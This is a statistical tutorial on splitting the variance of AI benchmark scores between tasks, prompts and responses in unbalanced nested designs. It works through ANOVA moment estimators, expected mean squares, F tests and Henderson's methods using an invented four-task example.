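# Estimating between-task and between-prompt variance in AI benchmarks with unbalanced nested designs: moment estimators and their error bars

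## What does a benchmark score average over, and what is its error bar about?

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. The result is usually one number, such as the share of correct answers, which averages over the kinds of problem in the benchmark, the wordings in which the model received them, and the individual answers it gave. Each of these adds variation, and variance-component estimation is the statistical method for dividing the total variation among such sources. Its oldest tools come from the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which R. A. Fisher developed for agricultural experiments in the 1920s. In 1953 the animal geneticist C. R. Henderson adapted them to data with unequal numbers in each group, which are common in benchmarks.

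One use of such a division is to give a score an error bar, a range showing how far off the score might be. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose a company wants to know how well a language model would serve as a kitchen assistant. It might test the model on converting measures, on scaling recipes and on spotting allergens. Each of these is a task, a group of questions testing one thing. To put the first task to the model, the testers write a template such as "Convert the following to grams:" and then another, "A cook asks how many grams this is:". Each wording is a prompt. "Two cups of flour" is an item, a single question that goes into the template, and a response is one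 scored answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. (Usage varies. In coding benchmarks a "task" is commonly one problem, which makes it an item in these terms.)

Each prompt belongs to only one task, because a template about grams can't be used for a task about allergens, and each response belongs to only one prompt. Statisticians call this design nested. In a crossed design, the same prompts appear with every task. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analyse crossed data in which the same 100 prompt variants are used with each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Many real benchmarks are partly crossed, which creates separate problems.

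A design is balanced if every task has the same number of prompts and every prompt has the same number of responses. The invented results below are nested and unbalanced, and each response answers a different item.

| Task | Correct/total for each prompt | Task total | Task mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/20, 12/20 | 28/40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5/10, 3/10 | 8/20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 36/40, 18/20, 14/20 | 68/80 | 0.85 |
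| 4 | 4/10, 7/10 | 11/20 | 0.55 |

### The nested model

The standard model for data of this shape writes each score as a sum:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the score of response $k$ to prompt $j$ of task $i$, and $\mu$ is the mean over the whole domain of tasks. The term $a_i$ is how far the difficulty of task $i$ shifts the score above or below $\mu$, $b_{ij}$ is how far prompt $j$ raises or lowers the score within its task, and $e_{ijk}$ is the remainder. There are $I$ tasks, task $i$ has $J_i$ prompts, and prompt $j$ of task $i$ has $n_{ij}$ responses. Task $i$ has $n_i$ responses in total, and all the tasks together have $N$. In the table, $I$ is 4, the $J_i$ are 2, 2, 3 and 2, and $N$ is 160.

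The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The model has three variance components: $\sigma_a^2$ between tasks, $\sigma_b^2$ between prompts within a task, and $\sigma_e^2$ between responses within a prompt. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Unbiased Estimation of Central Moments in Unbalanced Two- and Three-Level Models*, set out the same three-level structure for economic data, with terms that average zero and are independent of one another. Because the terms are independent, the variance of a single response's score is the sum of the components, $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

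But the responses are not independent. Two responses to the same prompt share both $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$, so their covariance (the extent to which they vary together) is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Two responses to different prompts of the same task share only $a_i$, so their covariance is $\sigma_a^2$. Responses from different tasks have zero covariance. A pooled standard error treats all 160 responses as independent draws, so it is usually too small.

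When scores are 0 or 1, the last term, $\sigma_e^2$, is an average over prompts with different variances. If the model gets a proportion $p$ of a prompt's items right, the variance of those scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for a prompt at 90% and 0.25 for a prompt at 50%. $\sigma_e^2$ also combines differences in difficulty between items with the model's inconsistency on any one item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates these two sources. In its example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, item difficulty contributes a variance of 1/12 and inconsistency contributes 1/6. Estimating them separately requires repeated responses to the same item, and the data in the table have only one response to each.

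An average also has a variance, since another sample would have given another average. The square root of that variance is the standard error. On the first prompt of Task 1, 16 of 20 responses were right, so the estimate is 0.80 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20/20}$, or 0.089. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 0.62 to 0.98. The 95% describes the method, in that 95% of intervals made this way over many repeated samples should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is called the coverage. It may differ from 95% here because the figure 1.96 comes from a normal approximation, which is rough with 20 responses.

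### Repeated samples of what?

An error bar can be about a rerun. The same four tasks and nine prompts go to the model again, with fresh items of the same kinds, and the question is how far the score would move. All the $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ stay where they are, and only the $e_{ijk}$ change. Or it can be about the wider domain from which the tasks are supposedly a sample: how would this model score on kitchen work in general? A second sample would then bring new tasks, with new $a_i$, and new prompts as well. For a balanced design with $J$ prompts in each task and $n$ responses to each prompt, the variance of the mean score is

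$$\text{rerun: } \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJn} \qquad\qquad \text{wider domain: } \frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJn}$$

The between-task variance appears only in the second expression, where it is divided by the number of tasks alone. Ten times as many responses per prompt would divide the last term by ten but leave $\sigma_a^2/I$ unchanged.

Rerunning the benchmark with new prompts for the same tasks would add the $\sigma_b^2$ term to the rerun variance. Keeping even the items the same would leave only the model's inconsistency, so the error bar would be narrower than $\sigma_e^2$ implies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds its analysis on this sort of distinction, applied to questions. NIST's announcement,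 *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual formula (standard deviation over the square root of the number of questions) gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

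A coding benchmark shows how much the choice matters. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming problems and computed both kinds of interval. The 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for rerunning the models on the same problems, and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when allowing for a different but equally reasonable set of problems.

The smallest of those figures, ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, seems to be small by chance. That model was the least consistent of the seven, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs on the same problem. If the runs were independent, 500 of them would give an interval of about ±1.5. The published figure comes from the spread of only five total scores. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this shortcut can be quite inaccurate.

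Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, and changed only the unit they treated as sampled. When they treated every combination of subject, question and prompt wording as a separate unit, 570,000 in all, the models' intervals did not overlap. When they treated the subjects as the units, the mean scores were identical, but the intervals overlapped and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth. When they treated the prompts as the units, the intervals were clearly separated again, even with only 57 prompts. The loss of certainty therefore came from the subjects themselves rather than from having fewer units.

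The narrow question is sometimes the right one, though rarely for benchmarks. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions, where the whole aim is to get those questions right, and famous open problems, which matter individually.

### Fixed tasks, random tasks

Statisticians describe this as a choice between fixed and random effects, but the terms cause a lot of confusion. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, counts five definitions in use and shows that they conflict. The useful one for error bars calls effects fixed when they are interesting in themselves and random when the interest is in the population behind them. Under this definition, whether effects are fixed or random depends on the claim being made, so the same four tasks can be fixed for one claim in a paper and random for another.

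Gelman also distinguishes the variance among the observed groups from the variance in the larger population of groups. In his extreme example, there are only two groups, with plenty of data on each. We then know the difference between those two groups almost exactly, but we still know very little about the variance in the population. Having four tasks is not much better, however many responses we collect for each one.

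One argument for treating hand-picked tasks as a random sample is that readers want to know how a model will do on new tasks. People who buy a kitchen assistant will ask it questions other than the 160 in the benchmark. Psychologists have debated the same issue for decades, about words and pictures. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain-imaging study in which a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Researchers want to conclude that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs, but an analysis that holds the words fixed supports only a conclusion about those six words. In most of the data sets they reanalysed, ignoring the variation between stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200%.

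Miller similarly supposes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, so that he can draw conclusions about the underlying skill. This assumption can be useful even when the list is complete. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a response to Gelman's paper, points out that economists who study the 50 American states to find a general law tend to regard them as part of a larger hypothetical population, although there are no other states.

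But few benchmarks draw their tasks at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used only random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Such choices can bias a score. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators have numbers that suit mental arithmetic, and results on them would not predict performance on larger numbers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for generalising from a benchmark score: test data independent of the models, independent draws from one distribution, and enough of them. The second can be relaxed to a random sample from some population, but benchmarks often fail even that. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) takes its 150 tasks from three public sources, with all the tasks in one family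 drawing on the same three discussion threads, and states that its tasks are not independent samples.

A weaker assumption, exchangeability, requires only that the task labels carry no information, so any task could have taken any other's place. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) notes that one finite benchmark can never prove this assumption. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) concludes that, without a sampling frame (a list to draw from) or a defensible case for exchangeability, results for a population of AI agents describe the named panel and cannot support claims about future submissions. The same reasoning applies to tasks.

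These objections are sound, but omitting the between-task variance does not answer them. Leaving $\sigma_a^2$ out of a claim about the wider domain amounts to setting it to zero, which assumes that all tasks are equally hard. That is a far stronger assumption than random sampling. It is better to keep the term and define the population narrowly. The 100 problems of Vrdoljak and colleagues were selected for difficulty against current leading models, so their wider interval applies to other problems that would pass the same filter, not to software work in general. No error bar corrects for a biased choice of tasks, and its width can also be wrong. Tasks that share sources resemble one another, which makes the bar too narrow, while deliberately spreading tasks across a domain may make it too wide.

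### The pooled mean and the equal-task mean

We have to choose which mean to report before we can put a correct error bar on it. The pooled mean averages over all responses, which gives 115/160, or 0.719, in the running data. The equal-task mean averages the four task means, which gives (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.85 + 0.55)/4, or 0.625. The two means differ by about nine points, although both are computed from the same model's answers.

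The gap arises because the task with the most responses is also the easiest. Each task's contribution is the difference between its number of responses and the average of 40, multiplied by the difference between its score and 0.625. Task 3 has 40 more responses than average and scores 0.225 higher, so it contributes 9. Task 2 has 20 fewer responses and scores 0.225 lower, so it contributes 4.5. Task 4 contributes 1.5 and Task 1 contributes nothing. These sum to 15, and dividing by the 160 responses gives the full gap of 0.094.

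If task size is unrelated to difficulty, both means estimate $\mu$ and differ only in precision. If the two are related, the equal-task mean still estimates $\mu$, the average over tasks, but the pooled mean estimates an average that weights each task by its number of responses. Collecting more tasks of the same sort will not remove this difference. Ben-Moshe and Genesove illustrate it with schools. Counting each teacher once describes how good teachers are, while giving large classes more weight describes the teaching that a randomly chosen pupil receives.

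For a benchmark, the pupil's view makes sense if task sizes match real use, for example if half of all kitchen queries look like Task 3. Often the sizes reflect only how many questions someone had time to write. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) includes a pooled score that gives equal weight to each of 128 coding, 140 language and 50 instruction-following problems, so language counts almost three times as much as instruction following. A user may want this weighting, but choosing it is a decision about what to measure.

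Precision, however, is a reason to give more weight to tasks with more responses. The mean of a 20-response task is noisier than that of an 80-response task, but the equal-task mean gives both the same weight. Ben-Moshe and Genesove treat precision as secondary, to be considered only after deciding what the average is meant to describe.

The same choice arises for prompts within a task. The 0.85 for Task 3 is the mean of all 80 responses. Averaging its three prompt means equally instead gives 0.833, which lowers the equal-task mean from 0.625 to 0.621.

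## How do ANOVA estimators split the variance when the design is unbalanced?

The variance of the scores for each prompt overstates how much wording matters, because chance also moves the scores. Suppose a model would get 70% of items right under any wording. With ten items per prompt, the prompt scores would still have a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3/10 = 0.021$, a standard deviation of more than 14 percentage points.

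The algebra is short. Averaging the nested model over the responses to one prompt gives

$$\bar y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + \bar e_{ij}$$

where $\bar e_{ij}$ is the average of $n_{ij}$ remainders and has variance $\sigma_e^2/n_{ij}$. Khuri (1986), in *An Exact Test for the Nesting Effect's Variance Component*, works from the same equation. Within a task, $\mu$ and $a_i$ are the same for every prompt, so they drop out of any comparison. Let $s_i^2$ be the variance of the $J_i$ observed prompt means in task $i$, computed with $J_i - 1$ in the denominator. Its expected value is

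$$E[s_i^2] = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{J_i}\sum_j \frac{1}{n_{ij}}$$

The second term is the average noise in the prompt means. Adding responses to each prompt reduces it, but adding prompts does not. In the running data, combining the four tasks with weights $J_i - 1$ gives a variance of 0.0223 for the prompt means. About 0.0118 of that, more than half, is noise. The variance of the four task means, 0.0375, is also too large as an estimate of between-task variance, because it includes noise from both prompts and responses.

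*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) divides the variance of a language model's outputs into variance between users' intents, variance between phrasings of the same intent, and a remainder. It defines the phrasing component using the expected response to each prompt, which in principle keeps noise out of that component. But a finite benchmark has only observed averages, so an estimator has to remove the noise.

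### Sums of squares and mean squares

ANOVA estimators remove it by subtraction. They start from three sums of squares, one for each level of the design:

$$SS_{\text{task}} = \sum_i n_i(\bar y_i - \bar y)^2 \qquad SS_{\text{prompt}} = \sum_{ij} n_{ij}(\bar y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2 \qquad SS_{\text{within}} = \sum_{ijk} (y_{ijk} - \bar y_{ij})^2$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the mean of all responses in task $i$, and $\bar y$ is the pooled mean. These are the formulas in SAS Institute's *The NESTED Procedure* (2016), the manual for a program that does this analysis.

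In Task 4, for example, the prompt scores of 0.40 and 0.70 are each 0.15 from the task mean of 0.55. Each prompt has 10 responses, so the task adds $2 \times 10 \times 0.15^2 = 0.45$ to the prompt sum of squares. Because every response scores 0 or 1, a prompt with a proportion $p$ correct adds $n_{ij}\,p(1-p)$ to the within-prompt sum. The first prompt of Task 1, with 16 of 20 correct, adds 3.2. Over the whole data set, the three sums are 3.994, 1.650 and 26.700, which add up to 32.344, the sum of squared deviations of all 160 scores from the pooled mean.

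Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so each mean uses one degree of freedom. Let $P$ be the total number of prompts, here 9. The degrees of freedom are $I - 1 = 3$ for tasks, $P - I = 5$ for prompts and $N - P = 151$ within prompts, and the mean squares are 1.331, 0.330 and 0.1768.

In a balanced design, each between-group variance is the difference between two mean squares divided by a fixed count. SAS Institute's manual has an example with reliability scores for cars from four makers, with three models per maker and three cars per model. The mean squares are 569.7 for makers, 264.9 for models and 14.6 for cars of the same model. Subtracting 14.6 from 264.9 and dividing by 3, the number of cars per model, gives a between-model variance of 83.4. Subtracting 264.9 from 569.7 and dividing by 9, the number of cars per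 maker, gives a between-maker variance of 33.9. With unequal counts, there is no single number of responses per prompt or per task to divide by.

### The expected mean squares

To find the right divisors, we need the expected value of each mean square, which is its average over repeated samples of tasks, prompts and responses. It helps to rewrite the sums of squares as differences. Define four uncorrected sums, one for each level at which we can average the scores:

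$$Q_{\text{response}} = \sum_{ijk} y_{ijk}^2 \qquad Q_{\text{prompt}} = \sum_{ij} n_{ij}\bar y_{ij}^2 \qquad Q_{\text{task}} = \sum_i n_i \bar y_i^2 \qquad Q_{\text{all}} = N\bar y^2$$

Then $SS_{\text{within}}$ is $Q_{\text{response}} - Q_{\text{prompt}}$, $SS_{\text{prompt}}$ is $Q_{\text{prompt}} - Q_{\text{task}}$, and $SS_{\text{task}}$ is $Q_{\text{task}} - Q_{\text{all}}$.

The expected square of any mean is $\mu^2$ plus the variance of that mean. A task mean contains the whole of $a_i$, a fraction $n_{ij}/n_i$ of each prompt effect and a fraction $1/n_i$ of each remainder, so its variance is

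$$\text{Var}(\bar y_i) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}^2}{n_i^2} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i}$$

Multiplying by $n_i$ and summing over tasks gives the expected value of $Q_{\text{task}}$, apart from a term $N\mu^2$. The coefficient of $\sigma_a^2$ is $N$, that of $\sigma_b^2$ is $\sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}^2/n_i$, and that of $\sigma_e^2$ is $I$, the number of tasks. The same steps give the other three rows of this table. Every row also includes $N\mu^2$, which cancels when one row is subtracted from another.

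| Uncorrected sum | Coefficient of $\sigma_a^2$ | Coefficient of $\sigma_b^2$ | Coefficient of $\sigma_e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_{\text{response}}$ | $N = 160$ | $N = 160$ | $N = 160$ |
| $Q_{\text{prompt}}$ | $N = 160$ | $N = 160$ | $P = 9$ |
| $Q_{\text{task}}$ | $N = 160$ | $\sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}^2/n_i = 70$ | $I = 4$ |
| $Q_{\text{all}}$ | $\sum_i n_i^2/N = 55$ | $\sum_{ij} n_{ij}^2/N = 22.5$ | $1$ |

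The 70 is the sum of 20, 10, 30 and 10 for the four tasks. For example, the value for task 3 is $(40^2 + 20^2 + 20^2)/80 = 30$.

Subtracting each row from the one above it and dividing by the degrees of freedom gives the expected mean squares:

$$E[MS_{\text{within}}] = \sigma_e^2$$

$$E[MS_{\text{prompt}}] = \sigma_e^2 + c_1\sigma_b^2, \qquad c_1 = \frac{N - \sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}^2/n_i}{P - I} = \frac{160 - 70}{5} = 18$$

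$$E[MS_{\text{task}}] = \sigma_e^2 + c_2\sigma_b^2 + c_3\sigma_a^2$$

$$c_2 = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}^2/n_i - \sum_{ij} n_{ij}^2/N}{I - 1} = \frac{70 - 22.5}{3} = 15.83, \qquad c_3 = \frac{N - \sum_i n_i^2/N}{I - 1} = \frac{160 - 55}{3} = 35$$

In a balanced design, $c_1$ and $c_2$ both equal the number of responses per prompt, and $c_3$ equals the number of responses per task. With unequal counts, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two different averages of the number of responses per prompt. The ordinary average in the running data is 17.8.

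Unequal task sizes always make $c_3$ smaller than the average task size, which is 40 here. If one task had 157 of the 160 responses and the other three had one each, $c_3$ would fall to about 2. The pooled mean would nearly equal the large task's mean, and the data would contain very little information about differences between tasks.

### Solving for the components

The method of moments sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves the equations. The bottom equation has one unknown, and each equation above it adds one more, so we start at the bottom:

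$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = 0.1768$$

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{0.330 - 0.1768}{18} = 0.0085$$

$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{1.331 - 0.1768 - 15.83 \times 0.0085}{35} = 0.0291$$

The hats mark estimates. As standard deviations, these are about 17 points between tasks, 9 points between prompts within a task, and 42 points between responses to one prompt. The last figure is large because a single response can only score 0 or 100. The three variance components add up to 0.2145, with 14% from tasks, 4% from prompts and 82% from responses. The estimated correlation is therefore 0.18 between two responses to the same prompt and 0.14 between two responses to different prompts of the same task.

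With average group sizes, the balanced method subtracts the prompt mean square from the task mean square and divides by 40. This gives a between-task variance of 0.0250, about 14% below the ANOVA estimate, because it subtracts slightly too much prompt variance ($c_2$ is smaller than $c_1$) and then divides by too large a number. For the between-prompt variance, dividing by the average size of 17.8 instead of 18 makes hardly any difference.

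*Unbalanced Nested ANOVA* (Stein, 2008) works through a less unbalanced example from a biology textbook. The data are 160 pH readings from the offspring of 15 dams, each mated with two or three sires, in litters of three to five. The coefficients are 4.29 and 4.38 for litters and 10.6 for dams, all close to the average number of readings per litter or dam. ANOVA estimates the variance as 8.52 between dams, 2.71 between litters and 24.74 within litters. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the usual likelihood method, gives 8.90, 2.65 and 24.81.

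Stein also corrected a genetics textbook's formula for the dam coefficient, which divided by the number of dams instead of the number of observations. In this example, the uncorrected formula gives a coefficient of 2.9 instead of 10.6, which would have made the between-dam variance nearly four times its correct value.

The method also needs some tasks with more than one prompt. If every task had only one, $P - I$ would be zero, there would be no prompt mean square, and the effects of task and wording would be impossible to separate. When other tasks have several prompts, a task with only one adds nothing to the prompt mean square but still helps to estimate the between-task variance.

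### Why the estimates are unbiased, and when they are not

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. ANOVA estimates of variance components are unbiased whether or not the data are normal (Lynch and Walsh, 1998), because the derivation used only means and variances, which combine in the same way whatever the shape of the distributions. This is useful for benchmarks, since scores of 0 and 1 are far from normally distributed.

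ANOVA estimates from unbalanced designs are unbiased if the coefficients come from the actual counts, as the derivation above shows. SAS Institute also describes its estimates for these designs as unbiased. Lynch and Walsh also warn that ANOVA estimates need well-balanced samples, which is too strict if the aim is only to avoid bias. Balance does help with precision. Graybill proved in 1954 that, in balanced nested designs, the ANOVA estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator built from squares and products of the scores.

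With unequal counts, that guarantee no longer holds, and there are several unbiased estimators to choose from. For instance, subtracting the noise from the variance of the raw prompt means gives a between-prompt variance of 0.0105 instead of 0.0085. Tukey (1957), in *Variances of Variance Components*, studied data with one level of groups and found that weighting the group means equally can work better than the classical weighting. In moderately unbalanced designs, this seemed to happen when the between-group variance exceeded half the within-group variance. In the running data, the between-task variance is only about a sixth of the within-prompt variance, so his result gives no strong reason to give up the classical weights.

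Unbiasedness requires the effects to average zero and be uncorrelated with one another. The model is usually written with independent effects, a stronger assumption that fails for scores of 0 and 1. If a prompt has a true success rate of 0.9, each remainder is either 0.1 or −0.9, so the spread of the remainders depends partly on the prompt's effect. The remainders still average zero at every success rate, so they are uncorrelated with the effects.

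The remainders must also be uncorrelated. If all ten items under a prompt concerned the same recipe, a model that misread the recipe might miss most of them. The noise in the prompt mean would then have a variance above $\sigma_e^2/10$, and the estimator would include the excess in the variance due to wording.

The model also gives each component a constant variance, but when scores are 0 or 1, the variance within a prompt depends on its success rate. The estimators are still unbiased if a prompt's number of responses is unrelated to its success rate. The within-prompt mean square and the noise in the prompt mean square are then weighted averages of the same variances, with the same expected value.

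But in the running example, the largest prompt is also one of the two easiest. Its 40 responses, 90% of them correct, pull the within-prompt mean square down to 0.177. If we estimate the variance separately for each prompt and weight the estimates as the prompt mean square does, the noise variance is 0.200. Subtracting 0.200 instead of 0.177 lowers the between-prompt variance estimate from 0.0085 to 0.0072. The between-task estimate barely changes, from 0.0291 to 0.0285.

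The ANOVA estimate can be further off when a task's number of responses is related to its difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a very large benchmark are 15 points easier than average and have 80 responses each, while the other half are 15 points harder and have 20 each. Counting every task once, the between-task variance is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The ANOVA estimator would converge to 0.0144, because the easy tasks have four-fifths of the responses and the pooled mean is therefore closer to their mean. The running data show the same relationship, but with only four tasks it could be a coincidence.

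### What happens to the F tests

Unequal counts harm ANOVA's significance tests more than they harm its estimates. If the data are balanced and normal, the sums of squares are independent of one another, and each one divided by its expected mean square follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The ratio of two mean squares with the same expected value then follows an exact F distribution, so the test compares each mean square with the one below it. For the cars, the ratio for makers is 2.15 and the p-value is 0.17, so a ratio that large would arise fairly often even if makers did not differ.

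Both properties depend on equal counts. A prompt mean has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_{ij}$ around the task's true mean. The prompt sum of squares weights each prompt by $n_{ij}$, which is right only if wording has no effect ($\sigma_b^2 = 0$). Otherwise, the sum no longer follows a chi-squared distribution. Independence fails because prompts with more responses count for more in the task mean. The first prompt of Task 3 accounts for half of that task's responses, so an unusually easy wording there would raise both the task mean and the spread between prompts.

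Even if tasks did not differ at all, the task mean square would have an expected value of $\sigma_e^2 + 15.83\sigma_b^2$ and the prompt mean square $\sigma_e^2 + 18\sigma_b^2$, so dividing one by the other does not give a proper F ratio. One remedy is to use the estimated components to build a denominator that matches the first of these expected values. In the running data this denominator is 0.312, which gives a ratio of 4.27 instead of 4.03. Satterthwaite's standard approximation then gives the degrees of freedom. Khuri (1988), in *Exact Tests for Variance Component Models With Unequal Cell Frequencies*, warns that tests of this kind can be quite unreliable, because their true critical values may depend on the other unknown components.

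SAS Institute's program leaves the F-test columns blank when the design is unbalanced, but the lowest test, for prompt effects within tasks, can still be used. If wording has no effect, the prompt means within a task vary only through noise, so the weights $n_{ij}$ are correct. With normal data, the ratio of the prompt mean square to the within-prompt mean square then has an exact F distribution. Here the ratio is 1.87 with 5 and 151 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. This p-value is approximate because the scores are not normal.

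There is also an exact test for the top level. Khuri's 1986 paper gives it for a normal model with two nested levels, although *Testing of Variance Components for Continuous Data from Nested Unbalanced Designs* (Sarkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes exact tests for unbalanced designs as missing from the literature. Khuri's test adds some of the variation within prompts to the prompt means so that all the means are equally noisy, which restores an exact F distribution. It requires more than $2P - 1$ responses, which is 17 for the running data, and those data have 160. The added noise can be chosen in many ways, so two analysts could get different results from the same data.

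An exact test can still have low power. Khuri calculated the test's power for a design with four groups, ten subgroups and a between-group variance three times each of the other variance components. At the 10% significance level, it would detect differences between groups 58% of the time, compared with 42 to 47% for three approximate tests. In another design, where only one of the five groups had more than one subgroup, the exact test's power never exceeded 18%. On a benchmark with four or five tasks, the test can therefore miss even large differences between tasks.

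### Adding suites above the tasks

Larger benchmarks often group tasks into suites, which adds a level to the design and a row and a column to the table of coefficients. Each entry in the table is a sum over the groups in its row. Each group contributes the sum of the squared sizes of its units at the column's level, divided by the size of the group. If the column's level is above the row's, the entry is $N$. As before, subtracting neighbouring rows and dividing by the degrees of freedom gives the coefficients in the expected mean squares.

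Suppose Tasks 1 and 2 form one suite, with 60 responses, and Tasks 3 and 4 form another, with 100. With $\sigma_s^2$ for the variance between suites, the table becomes:

| Uncorrected sum | $\sigma_s^2$ | $\sigma_a^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ | $\sigma_e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompts | 160 | 160 | 160 | 9 |
| Tasks | 160 | 160 | 70 | 4 |
| Suites | 160 | 101.33 | 42.67 | 2 |
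| All | 85 | 55 | 22.5 | 1 |

The entry 101.33, for example, is $(40^2 + 20^2)/60 + (80^2 + 20^2)/100$. The old task sum of squares splits into 1.354 between suites (one degree of freedom) and 2.640 between tasks within suites (two degrees of freedom). The mean square for tasks within suites is 1.320, and its expected value is $\sigma_e^2 + 13.67\sigma_b^2 + 29.33\sigma_a^2$. The expected mean square for suites is $\sigma_e^2 + 20.17\sigma_b^2 + 46.33\sigma_a^2 + 75\sigma_s^2$.

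Adding the suite level doesn't change the estimates for prompts and responses, because we solve from the lowest level up. The estimated between-task variance, which now describes tasks within the same suite, rises from 0.029 to 0.035. The estimated between-suite variance is −0.008. A true variance can't be negative, but we compute this estimate by subtraction, which can give a negative result, especially with only two suites.

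Gower (1962), in *Variance component estimation for unbalanced hierarchical classifications*, set out a systematic way to compute these coefficients and discussed how to program it. Modern software can use a matrix formula that covers crossed designs as well. In SigmaZone's *Expected mean squares*, the documentation for a statistics program, the coefficient of component $B$ in the mean square for term $T$ is

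$$c_{TB} = \frac{\text{trace}(\mathbf{P}_T \mathbf{Z}_B \mathbf{Z}_B^\top)}{\nu_T}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{Z}_B$ has a 1 where a response belongs to a group of $B$ and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\mathbf{P}_T$ produces the sum of squares for $T$ from the scores, and $\nu_T$ is the degrees of freedom of $T$. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the trace of $\mathbf{P}_T$ should equal $\nu_T$. SigmaZone's program checks this and does not run the analysis if the two differ.

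PROC NESTED in SAS does all of this and needs only the statements `class task prompt;` and `var score;`. Adding suites changes the first statement to `class suite task prompt;`. The data must first be sorted by the class variables in the order listed, or the results may be wrong.

In R, the VCA package does the same with `anovaVCA(score ~ task/prompt, Data = results)`, where the slash nests prompts within tasks. According to R Documentation's *(V)ariance (C)omponent (A)nalysis*, the package's tests compare its results with those of SAS on balanced and unbalanced data. By default, VCA sets negative estimates to zero, so it would report the between-suite variance above as 0.

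Neither program can detect whether the nesting in the code matches the real design. CRAN's guide *R-Package VCA for Variance Component Analysis* has an example in which laboratories test the same three lots of a chemical on three devices. Wrongly coding the lots as nested within devices raises the lots' share of the variance from 25% to 34% and lowers the devices' share from 22% to 13%. The mistake is visible in the output, which lists six degrees of freedom for lots, although three lots can have only two.

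## What did Henderson add, and why is there more than one unbiased answer?

Before Henderson, statisticians could already estimate variance components from unbalanced nested data. According to Van Vleck (1998), in *Charles Roy Henderson*, they had no method for unbalanced crossed data. Henderson encountered this problem as a doctoral student at Iowa State College in the late 1940s. His thesis was about crosses between inbred lines of pigs, where each record depends on the father's line, the mother's line and the conditions on the farm. Many combinations of lines never occurred. He needed the variance components because they determine how much of an animal's record a breeder should credit to its genes.

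Henderson developed what we now call Methods 1 and 3 in his thesis and added Method 2 somewhat later. He presented the methods in 1951 at a conference in North Carolina, where R. A. Fisher encouraged him to publish. The resulting paper, *Estimation of variance and covariance components* (Henderson, 1953), illustrated them with butterfat records of cows from an artificial breeding program.

### Methods 1, 2 and 3

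Like the ANOVA estimator, all three methods are methods of moments, but each uses different quadratic quantities (sums of squares and products of the scores). *Improving Henderson's method 3 approach when estimating variance components* (Al-Sarraj and von Rosen, 2007) compares these quantities and the models each method can handle.

Method 1 uses uncorrected sums of squares like the four $Q$ sums for the nested design, with one for each factor and, in a crossed design, one for each combination of factors. The row-by-column interaction term is the sum for the cells, minus the sums for rows and columns, plus the sum for the overall mean. With unequal counts this term can be negative, so it is not a true sum of squares. The method takes little computation because it needs only totals and counts.

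Method 1 allows no fixed effect except the overall mean. The mean's term, $N\mu^2$, cancels when we subtract one sum from another, but the effect of a language or an answer format enters the sums in different amounts and generally doesn't cancel.

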